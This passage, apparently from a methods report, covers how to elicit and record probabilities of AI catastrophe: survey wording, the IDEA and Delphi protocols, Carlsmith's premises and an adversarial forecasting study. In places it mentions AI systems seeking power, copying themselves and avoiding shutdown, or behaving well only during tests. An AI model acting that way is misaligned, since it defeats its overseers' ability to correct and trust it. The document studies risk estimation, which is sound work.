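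Deaths can be counted, but respondents interpreted "permanent human disempowerment", the Summit organisers' phrase, in different ways. One attendee didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around. Another excluded the case where humanity deliberately hands power to a successor species that keeps many of its values. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

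An answer can depend heavily on which of these readings the respondent adopts. Someone who puts 10% on extinction, 15% on a takeover by AI that cares nothing for human values, and 20% on a voluntary handover to AI that shares those values would answer 45% if they count the handover as disempowerment and 25% if they don't. The organisers could have avoided the problem by asking about the three outcomes separately, though this would have made the survey longer.

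Open Philanthropy's question raised similar doubts. In the discussion under *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023), one reader asked whether an existential catastrophe meant something like near-term extinction, or any future substantially worse than it could have been. Schukraft replied that the wider reading was debatable, and that entrants could write about extinction, unrecoverable collapse or dystopia if they preferred. The same reader asked whether "an AGI system" meant a single machine, and was told that losing control of a whole ecosystem of AGIs was also an acceptable topic. That flexibility suits an essay contest, but if the judges read the question as loosely as entrants were allowed to, some of the spread between 5% and 50% may come from differing definitions.

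Answers also depend on which causes of catastrophe the question covers, and the Summit organisers named none. At least one attendee's answer included nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation. The expert panel's forecasts give some idea of the difference this makes. Assuming AI advances rapidly, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of an AI-related one. Scaling the Summit's 25% down by the same proportion would be wrong, because the events differ and Summit attendees probably attribute more of the total risk to AI.

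Even a question that names AI as the cause can be interpreted in different ways. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If terrorists release a virus in 2045 after a chatbot has helped them with one step, the two groups might disagree about whether AI caused the deaths. "Would this have happened without AI?" is a clearer test than "Did AI cause it?", though forecasters would still disagree about some cases.

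### Converting a conditional estimate

Beckstead published enough numbers for readers to estimate his unconditional risk. His 15% is conditional on AGI by 2070, and he also gave a 20% chance of AGI by 1 January 2043 and a 60% chance by 1 January 2100. He didn't give a probability for AGI by 2070, so readers would first need to estimate it.

A straight line between his two dates rises 40 percentage points in 57 years, or about 0.70 points a year. By 1 January 2070, 27 years after the first date, it has risen 18.9 points, which gives a probability of about 39%. The rest is one multiplication:

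P(AGI by 2070) × P(catastrophe, given AGI by 2070) = 0.39 × 0.15 ≈ 5.8%

The straight line is the easiest assumption to test. Beckstead described his distribution as roughly a trapezoid from 2022 to 2100, with about twice as much weight on each year at the start as at the end, plus a long tail after 2100. A trapezoid with those proportions and a total of 60% gives almost exactly his 20% by 2043, which suggests that it is a fair reading of his words. It gives about 41% by 2070, because more of the probability falls in the earlier decades, and the product becomes 6.2%. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the probability by 2070 must lie between his 20% by 2043 and his 60% by 2100, so the product must lie between 3% and 9%.

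Other assumptions concern what the 5.8% covers. It is tempting to call it "the risk by 2070", but 2070 is the deadline for AGI only. An AGI built in 2065 that gradually took control and drove humanity to extinction in 2110 would count. The figure also leaves out AGI that arrives later. The full sum is

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe, given A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe, given not A)

where A is AGI by 2070, and Beckstead published nothing for the last term. If he thought AGI built between 2070 and 2100 was equally dangerous, it would add about three points and bring the total to 9%. He might well have thought it safer, since people would have had longer to prepare.

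For the same reason, multiplying his 15% by his 20% is not a reliable way to find the risk from AGI built before 2043. The 15% is an average over every arrival date up to 2070, and an early AGI might be more dangerous than a late one.

A system too limited to transform the economy might still escape control and wipe out humanity, and a purely economic definition of AGI would not count this as an AGI catastrophe. Beckstead's definition covers this case because it automatically counts a system as AGI if it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential.

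The same conversion does not work for Open Philanthropy. Its judges' estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their conditional estimates of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. The judge who gave 45% may not be the one who gave 50%, so multiplying the two high figures could produce an estimate that no judge holds. There is also no figure for AGI by 2070. Converting a group's answers requires each person's answers to both questions.

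An interviewer needs only three estimates: the chance of AGI by 2070, the chance of catastrophe before 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, and the chance of catastrophe before 2100 if it does not. Open Philanthropy's question gave no date for the catastrophe, saying only that humanity "will suffer" one. One entrant asked Open Philanthropy about this, doubting that the judges wanted to hear about an AGI that went rogue in 2500. The entrant planned to stop at the end of this century, but another could reasonably have chosen 2200.

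### Assumptions about progress and policy

Every forecast of AI risk also assumes something about how people will respond to the danger. One reader of the Future Fund's announcement asked whether the fund had assumed in its probabilities that no major policy would slow AI down. The fund's grants were themselves meant to lower the risk it was estimating. Two legislators might both put the risk at 5%, one because she thinks AI is fairly safe and the other because he expects Congress to regulate it strictly. If Congress then decides not to, only his estimate should rise.

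The ninth wave of the expert panel dealt with part of this by fixing the speed of progress. In the slow scenario, AI by 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity:

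| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarised this as roughly a fivefold increase, which holds for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is more than twelve.

Scenarios like these help locate a disagreement. If two officials both give 2% for one scenario and 10% for the other, but one expects slow progress and the other rapid, they agree about the danger and should debate how fast AI will progress. Describing what AI can do also avoids the term AGI. Some decision-makers distrust the term, and people who think a condition is meaningless can't give a meaningful estimate that depends on it. Several of the security professionals surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues rejected the term in their written comments, and one wrote that AGI and ASI were not "useful constructs to inform policy".

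Calculating a forecaster's overall estimate requires the probability they give each scenario as well as the risk they estimate within it. If a forecaster gives slow progress a 30% chance, rapid progress 30% and something in between 40%, and estimates the risk of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress, 4% in the middle case and 10% under rapid progress, their overall estimate should be 0.3 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.2%.

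The forecasters estimated the risk in worlds where progress turns out to be slow, for whatever reason, so the fivefold difference is not an estimate of the benefit of a law that slows AI. In some of those worlds, progress may be slow because governments cooperated or companies became more cautious, and either change would also reduce the risk in other ways. A law that slowed American companies while their rivals carried on might reduce the risk much less. To find out what decision-makers think a policy would achieve, a surveyor has to make the policy itself the condition in the question.

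### Five years instead of a century

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did something close to that, with a much earlier deadline, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the period from late 2025 to late 2030. The University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group, ran the survey as a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the Barometer report, is among the many experts listed as co-authors, so the two surveys are not entirely independent.

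Experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk within their expertise. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a world where governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within the five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With pragmatic efforts, that estimate fell to 12%, and five risks, including this one, stayed above 10%. The estimate for the competitive race between developers and states fell more, from 16.6% to 7%.

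The 21.5% estimate is more than 20 times what the median panellist gave for a catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress. Much of the gap comes from the threshold for catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues set at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage to something like democracy on a civilisational scale. The financial threshold is much easier to reach. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so five more years at that rate would pass $100 billion. An expert who added up losses over the whole period and attributed most of them to AI could have counted ordinary online fraud as a catastrophe.

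Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that their definition is more lenient than the 800 million deaths used in a forecasting tournament, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" efforts short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore shows that experts expect action to help, but not which action they expect to help.

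Readers also cannot combine the estimates for separate risks into an overall probability of catastrophe, because the categories overlap (an AI that helps to design a bioweapon fits at least two of them) and one disaster could set off another. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers against inferring it.

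A five-year deadline suits decision-makers because it roughly matches a budget or a term of office, and everyone will know the outcome by 2031. But it is a poor way to measure fear of AGI, because the typical Barometer respondent expected AGI-like systems in 2032, after the period ends. If an official considered the next five years safe but the following twenty extremely dangerous, the results would include only the first judgement.

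### How much wording changes the answer

A survey can measure how much the wording of a question matters by randomly assigning different wordings to its respondents. Comparing separate surveys is less exact, because their respondents differ too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment from the AI Impacts survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. The researchers' forecasts are now dated, but the effects of the wording are still informative.

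Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| Stated cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

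The last question is narrower than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction. Its probability therefore can't be higher, yet the median answer was twice as high. The medians exaggerate the effect a little because so many people answer in round numbers like 5% and 10%. But chance wouldn't easily explain the difference between the means, and the 2022 survey found the same two medians. A likely reason is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture. Beckstead and Open Philanthropy both specified loss of control, so their figures could be higher than if they had asked the broader question about AI in general.

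Adding a 100-year deadline hardly changed the answers. Perhaps most respondents thought the danger would come within a century anyway, or paid little attention to the date.

The answer format had a larger effect. In another part of the survey, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. One would expect a higher figure than in the direct questions, because respondents were already assuming advanced AI and the worst category was at least as broad. Having to leave room for good outcomes probably lowered the figure. An interviewer who asks only about catastrophe may therefore get a higher figure than one who asks about the full range of outcomes.

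Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked about dates. They gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for the probability of the milestone by each, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for the years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. The Barometer and the Summit survey both asked for years, the method that produces earlier dates, while Beckstead and Open Philanthropy gave probabilities for a fixed year. This change of format may explain some of the apparent shortening of timelines between 2022 and 2026, although AI's rapid progress is surely the main cause.

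The largest gap appeared between "tasks" and "occupations". Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they did not give the same chance of automating every occupation until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not say what caused the gap. Respondents to the occupations question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have thought more about physical work. Some Summit attendees raised the issue of physical work about their own AGI question, which covered more than 90% of roles, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

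When probabilities are very small, the format of the question can affect answers more than anything else does. Grace and colleagues cite a survey by Karger and colleagues that asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. The median answer was 5% with one format and about 1 in 15 million, nearly six orders of magnitude lower, with the other, which gave the odds of some unlikely events as examples. Most people have no settled number in mind for such an event, so they rely on the scale they are shown. AI researchers are more used to numbers and to the subject, so the format would probably affect their answers less.

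The Barometer's ranges avoided the need to write out tiny numbers, but a majority of respondents chose the lowest range, below 1%, for extinction within 50 years. That range includes both 0.9% and one in a million, a 9,000-fold difference that would decide many cost-benefit analyses. Adding options such as "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 100,000" would separate these respondents, but might also lower some answers, because respondents would see that small numbers are normal. A surveyor with enough respondents can give each version to half of them and report both results. With only 111 respondents, using one scale and keeping it unchanged in later years is probably better, because any bias would at least stay constant.

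### Likelihood and worry

Some surveys leave out probability and ask people what worries them. The University College London team that Karanam describes asked AI researchers one open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. About 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and the effect on jobs at 7%.

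The result is compatible with Grace and colleagues' finding that more than half of AI researchers gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 5% chance. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction 5% likely may well name misinformation, especially if it is already causing harm. Someone else may give extinction a 0.1% chance and worry only about that, because it would be so much worse than the other risks.

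The 3% also depends on how the team categorised the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately, although some of those answers could have been about the same danger. Even if they all were, the total would be only about 10%, so most researchers do worry more about other things, though this doesn't mean they consider extinction very unlikely.

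Saeri and colleagues collected both kinds of answer in one study. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of 24 when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but twentieth by expected severity. This may be partly because experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their concerns from the whole list. Grace and colleagues point out that questions about concern are also ambiguous, since a scenario may deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

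A member of Congress who names deepfakes as their top worry about AI could put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% or at 20%, so a briefer who wants the probability will have to ask for it. The top worry may be more useful than a probability for predicting what a legislator will talk about or which bill they will sponsor.

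## Drawing out a best guess, its range and the reasons for it

Few officials have a settled probability in mind, so even a well-worded question about AI risk may get an answer that depends on what they read that morning, who is listening and how long they have to think. Researchers who rely on experts' guesses about coral reefs or rare diseases face the same difficulty and have developed standard procedures to reduce it. These procedures improve the estimate more than the explanation for it. People tend to reveal their reasons when they break an estimate into steps or argue with someone who disagrees.

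### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Its developers have used it in conservation, intelligence analysis and biosecurity, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. Participants first investigate the question alone and answer it in private. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, recommend asking for four things in this order:

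1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best estimate
4. the person's confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

Asked when AGI will arrive, an official might give 2029 as the earliest plausible year, 2049 as the latest, 2034 as her best guess, and 75% as her confidence that the range contains the true year. Starting with the extremes makes her consider why AGI might come early or late before she settles on 2034. If she had started with 2034, she would probably have built a narrow range around it.

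The facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names. Participants check whether they understood the question the same way, challenge one another's evidence and mention facts that others missed. They do not have to reach agreement. Each person answers again in private, and an analyst combines these second answers mathematically.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, collected their answers remotely and later compared them with monitoring data. The groups' combined answers were almost always more accurate than those of individuals. Answers also improved after discussion, partly because it cleared up ambiguous wording. Nobody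 can run the same test on the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, so the evidence that discussion would help there is indirect. Discussion would at least reveal when two people mean different things by "disempowerment".

The fourth question doesn't work when the quantity is the probability of a one-off event, because nobody will measure the true percentage. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes using IDEA to predict whether social science findings would replicate, with participants asked only for a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. For AI risk, a facilitator could ask how likely the person's own estimate is to stay within the range after another month of study.

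### Other formats, and what an official will sit through

In a Delphi study, such as the one Saeri and colleagues ran, participants also revise their answers, but usually in writing and without meeting. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run for RAND, a US research institute, in January and February 2025. The study's 24 American experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measure were, but did not estimate the probability of catastrophe.

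By the end, the experts were more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks ranked highest, and mandatory audits and standards were among the lowest.

This shift may have happened because participants learned from one another's objections or moved towards what seemed to be the majority view. Events may also have influenced them, since President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI in the month the study began. Only learning from objections would be a reason to trust the final answers more than the initial ones. Organisers can partly separate the causes by asking everyone who changes an answer to write down why.

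| Format | What the participant does | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questionnaire | Answers once, alone | 30 to 50 minutes for the AI Risk Barometer | Nobody notices a misread question |
| Facilitated interview | Answers and explains to one person | One sitting | The interviewer can influence the answer |
| Delphi | Answers in writing two or more times | Several short sittings over weeks | People drop out, and can't question one another directly |
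| IDEA | Answers, discusses, answers again | A discussion and two private answers, over two to six weeks | Organisers must get busy people together |

Most serving officials would probably agree to one sitting of under an hour, which is about what the Barometer required. Some military personnel have given more time. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* describes an IDEA exercise in which 33 participants, some from the armed forces, scored issues involving AI and human enhancement twice, with a workshop in between. But the participants had joined a research panel, which few ministers would do.

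Jiang and colleagues compared ways of running IDEA. Meeting in person engages people but requires travel, while email suits busy people but engages them less. The researchers recommend video calls, and in their own work they offered experts a choice of three sessions.

If an official will not join a group, an interviewer can still follow most of the procedure. The official writes down a range and a best guess before any conversation. The interviewer then shows the official a page of anonymous answers and reasons from earlier respondents, discusses them and asks for a second answer. This would fit into 45 minutes, although the official would miss the chance to argue with peers. The interviewer needs to choose the earlier answers carefully, because showing only high estimates would push the second answer up.

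### Common distortions

Anchoring is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. An interviewer who mentions Beckstead's 15% before asking for an estimate may get answers near 15%. Hemming and colleagues left past data and trends out of their questionnaire unless the information was public and participants needed it to understand the question. Collecting each person's answer privately before the group talks also helps. Jiang and colleagues warn that experts who estimate two related quantities in a row can anchor on their own first answer. Reversing the order of the questions for half the respondents would show how much the order affects their estimates.

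Round numbers are hard to avoid. Someone who says 5% may mean anything from 3% to 8%, and an answer of 1% may only mean "small". Jiang and colleagues suggest familiar frequencies, such as how many of 20 patients would recover, but "out of 20" allows only steps of five percentage points. For small risks, an interviewer could ask whether the event is more or less likely than rolling a double six (just under 3%). Such comparisons can also act as anchors, so it is best to offer one above the person's first answer and one below.

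People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The four-question format reduces this overconfidence, according to research that Hemming and colleagues cite, perhaps because it is easier to choose a range first and then judge how far to trust it. An analyst can then stretch everyone's range to the same confidence level. The official who gave 2029 to 2049 with 75% confidence, and a best guess of 2034, would need a range 90/75 = 1.2 times as wide for 90% confidence. The five years below her best guess become six and the 15 years above it become 18, so the new range is 2028 to 2052. This assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the range's width, which is only roughly true.

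Some people give lower numbers in public than in private, as did the researcher who recalled softening estimates for sceptical listeners. Hemming and colleagues had participants choose code names, and the organisers of the national security exercise kept scores anonymous in both rounds. In a group from one department, though, colleagues may recognise one another's reasoning, and a junior official may not want to contradict the director. Asking the director to speak last would help. An interviewer can also ask for both a confidential estimate and one the official would defend publicly. A large gap between them would show that the official's public statements are a poor guide to their beliefs.

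### Breaking an estimate into steps

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which influenced both funders, shows how to record reasons and numbers together. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

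| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
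| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explained each figure. For example, he gave a 35% chance that the damage would stay below $1 trillion, partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings first. He gave only a 40% chance that damage above that level would lead to the end of human control, because $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control.

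A reader who accepts Carlsmith's argument but disagrees with one figure can replace that figure and recalculate the total. Becoming certain that safe systems are much harder to build would raise the total from 5.1% to 12.8%. Certainty that a permanent loss of power is a catastrophe would raise it only to 5.4%, so debating that premise could do little to raise Carlsmith's estimate.

The steps also make it easier to compare Carlsmith's estimate with Beckstead's. Assuming the first premise, that such systems become feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's risk estimate is 7.9%. Beckstead's is 15% if AGI arrives by then. Their definitions differ and Beckstead set no deadline for the catastrophe, but the gap is consistent with his remark that Carlsmith's estimates were perhaps somewhat low.

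Carlsmith got an estimate of about 1% when he assigned low probabilities to his premises and about 40% when he assigned high ones. His central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Few people report such variation, but an interviewer could measure it by asking the same question again a week later.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Expecting the technology to arrive sooner cannot explain the whole change. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, and adding the one or two points he allowed for scenarios outside the six premises would still give a total just below 10%. He must have changed his mind about something else too, but critics can't tell which estimate to challenge. Anyone who updates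 a record like this should update the estimate for each premise as well as the total.

### Whether multiplying many steps biases the answer

Critics of this method argue that it produces estimates that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the result. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step will give at most 53% to a six-step argument and 28% to a twelve-step one, however strong the steps are.

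People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. To judge whether AI systems would go on to disempower humanity, a reader has to picture a world where companies have deployed dangerous systems that have already done $1 trillion of damage. Someone still thinking of an ordinary year will put too much faith in regulators, who have already failed in that world. The product of the probabilities also covers only one route to disaster, although Carlsmith's allowance for other scenarios partly corrects for this.

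*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* questions Carlsmith's approach of listing what must happen for a catastrophe to occur. The reviewer would rather ask how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely, which also takes several steps. If there are six steps and each has a 90% chance of success, humanity has a 47% chance of failing. Nate Soares of MIRI similarly thought that the argument should list the many ways to fail. His figures for a three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

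Carlsmith accepted that such biases could affect his estimate, but replied that someone who estimates the conclusion directly may not notice how many separate things it requires. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that he did not think giving up decomposition would solve the problem. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. A version about the chance of avoiding catastrophe gave about 95%.

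These checks are weak evidence, because Carlsmith already knew the answer he had reached and deliberately made the versions consistent. The comparison with Soares is more useful, because both used three steps and their results still differ by a factor of about 17. The number of steps therefore can't explain most of their disagreement. To measure the bias itself, a surveyor could randomly give some respondents the six-step version, others the three-step version and the rest only the conclusion. With a single official, the surveyor can more easily ask for the overall estimate first and the steps afterwards. If the official says 20% but the steps multiply to 4%, the surveyor will probably learn more from working out why than from either number.

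### A two-month argument between sceptics and the concerned

Decomposition shows where one person's number comes from. To find out why people disagree, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks on this in April and May 2023. The project followed the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters had largely failed to persuade each other.

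The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise the other person's view before looking for cruxes.

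Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population or economy tiny for a million years, so it excluded a future in which people lived comfortably under permanent AI rule.

#### Finding and scoring cruxes

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Participants then spent about an hour on each of four questions, including one about economic growth by 2070.

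For each crux, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not, since the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the person's current estimate. For example, a participant might put the risk at 20%, give a crux a 35% chance and move to 28% if it happened. Their estimate if it didn't happen would have to be 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

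The researchers then calculated the crux's value of information, which is how much learning the answer would change a person's estimate on average. They used logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If *u* is the current estimate, *c* the probability of the crux, and *u₁* and *u₀* the estimates if it does or doesn't happen, then

value of information = *c* × D(*u₁*, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*u₀*, *u*)

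where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). The best possible crux would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The one in the example is worth about 2% of that, which was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

A separate score, the value of discrimination, measured how much a crux would narrow the gap between two people. The highest-scoring question was whether the testing organisation METR, or a similar one, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

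In one typical pair, the sceptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The gap would grow to about 30 points if METR found these abilities and shrink to about 19 if it did not. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of such a finding, so on average the gap would shrink by about one point. Even the best crux would remove only about 5% of the disagreement. Most of the narrowing would come from the concerned participant lowering their estimate if METR did not find the abilities. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR did find them, but saw only a 1% chance of that finding.

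Some popular topics were not cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if US growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deployment. Participants were more divided about global growth above 15% in a single year before 2070, which ten thought would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one and four no change. A briefer who tells a legislator that AI is about to transform the economy may therefore make the legislator less worried.

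#### How far the groups moved

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The debate itself changed the estimates very little, and the concerned group accounts for almost all of the convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so they did not clearly move towards the other side.

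Those three revisions also cast doubt on self-reported cruxes. Concerned participants had often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates because of growing political attention. Estimates also varied with the time spent on a question. The concerned group considered a scenario in which AI kills people in two incidents, the second worse than the first. Their median estimate if it happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17%, below their starting point, when they spent an hour. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. A crux that an official names at the end of a short interview is therefore best treated as provisional.

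### What kind of disagreement was left

In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

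The concerned participants and the sceptics differed over what would happen next and how fast. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics expected robotics to lag behind, some important tasks to keep needing people, and society to hold back some systems. They also thought killing everyone would be very difficult, but this explains only part of the gap between the groups. The median probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 was still 32% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics.

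The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it across the centuries. A funder who cares mainly about the next 20 years should therefore see a deep disagreement here, but one who cares equally about all future generations might not.

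The hardest disagreement to resolve was about what counts as evidence. Sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. Carlsmith and his critics had disagreed about the same thing, and new facts about AI will not easily settle it.

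Each side also trusted its own experts. For each group, the most informative crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants treated a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. The names of the people a decision-maker trusts may therefore be among the most useful things to record.

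The sample was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed with each other, so the results don't show how common each view is. They are better evidence of what prolonged debate can achieve, since these participants were patient, paid and supported by moderators, yet changed their views very little.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and found a similar division. Respondents in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Those in the other expect advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so even among those who see AI as a tool, many take the danger seriously.

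The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin with such basic concepts.

That advice assumes that learning the concepts makes people more worried, but people who are already worried may read more about the concepts. The 2023 sceptics are a counterexample, since they read the main arguments and could repeat them accurately, yet their estimates stayed near 0.1%. Field's sample is also limited, because only about 10% of the 1,090 people contacted replied, and the safety researchers, about ten people, came mostly from a single fellowship programme. The practical lesson for interviewers is to ask first whether a person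 has come across an argument, and then what they think of it.

### A template for the record

A usable record of someone's reasoning can fit on one page. The entries below are for an imaginary programme officer at a foundation.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Person, date and setting | Programme officer, 3 December 2026; personal view, confidential, 45-minute interview |
| Exact question | Probability that people lose control of AI and an existential catastrophe follows before 2100 |
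| First answer | 8%, before seeing anyone else's |
| Final answer and range | 10%; expects to stay between 3% and 25% after another month of study |
| Reason for any change | Had not considered AI systems that behave well only during tests |
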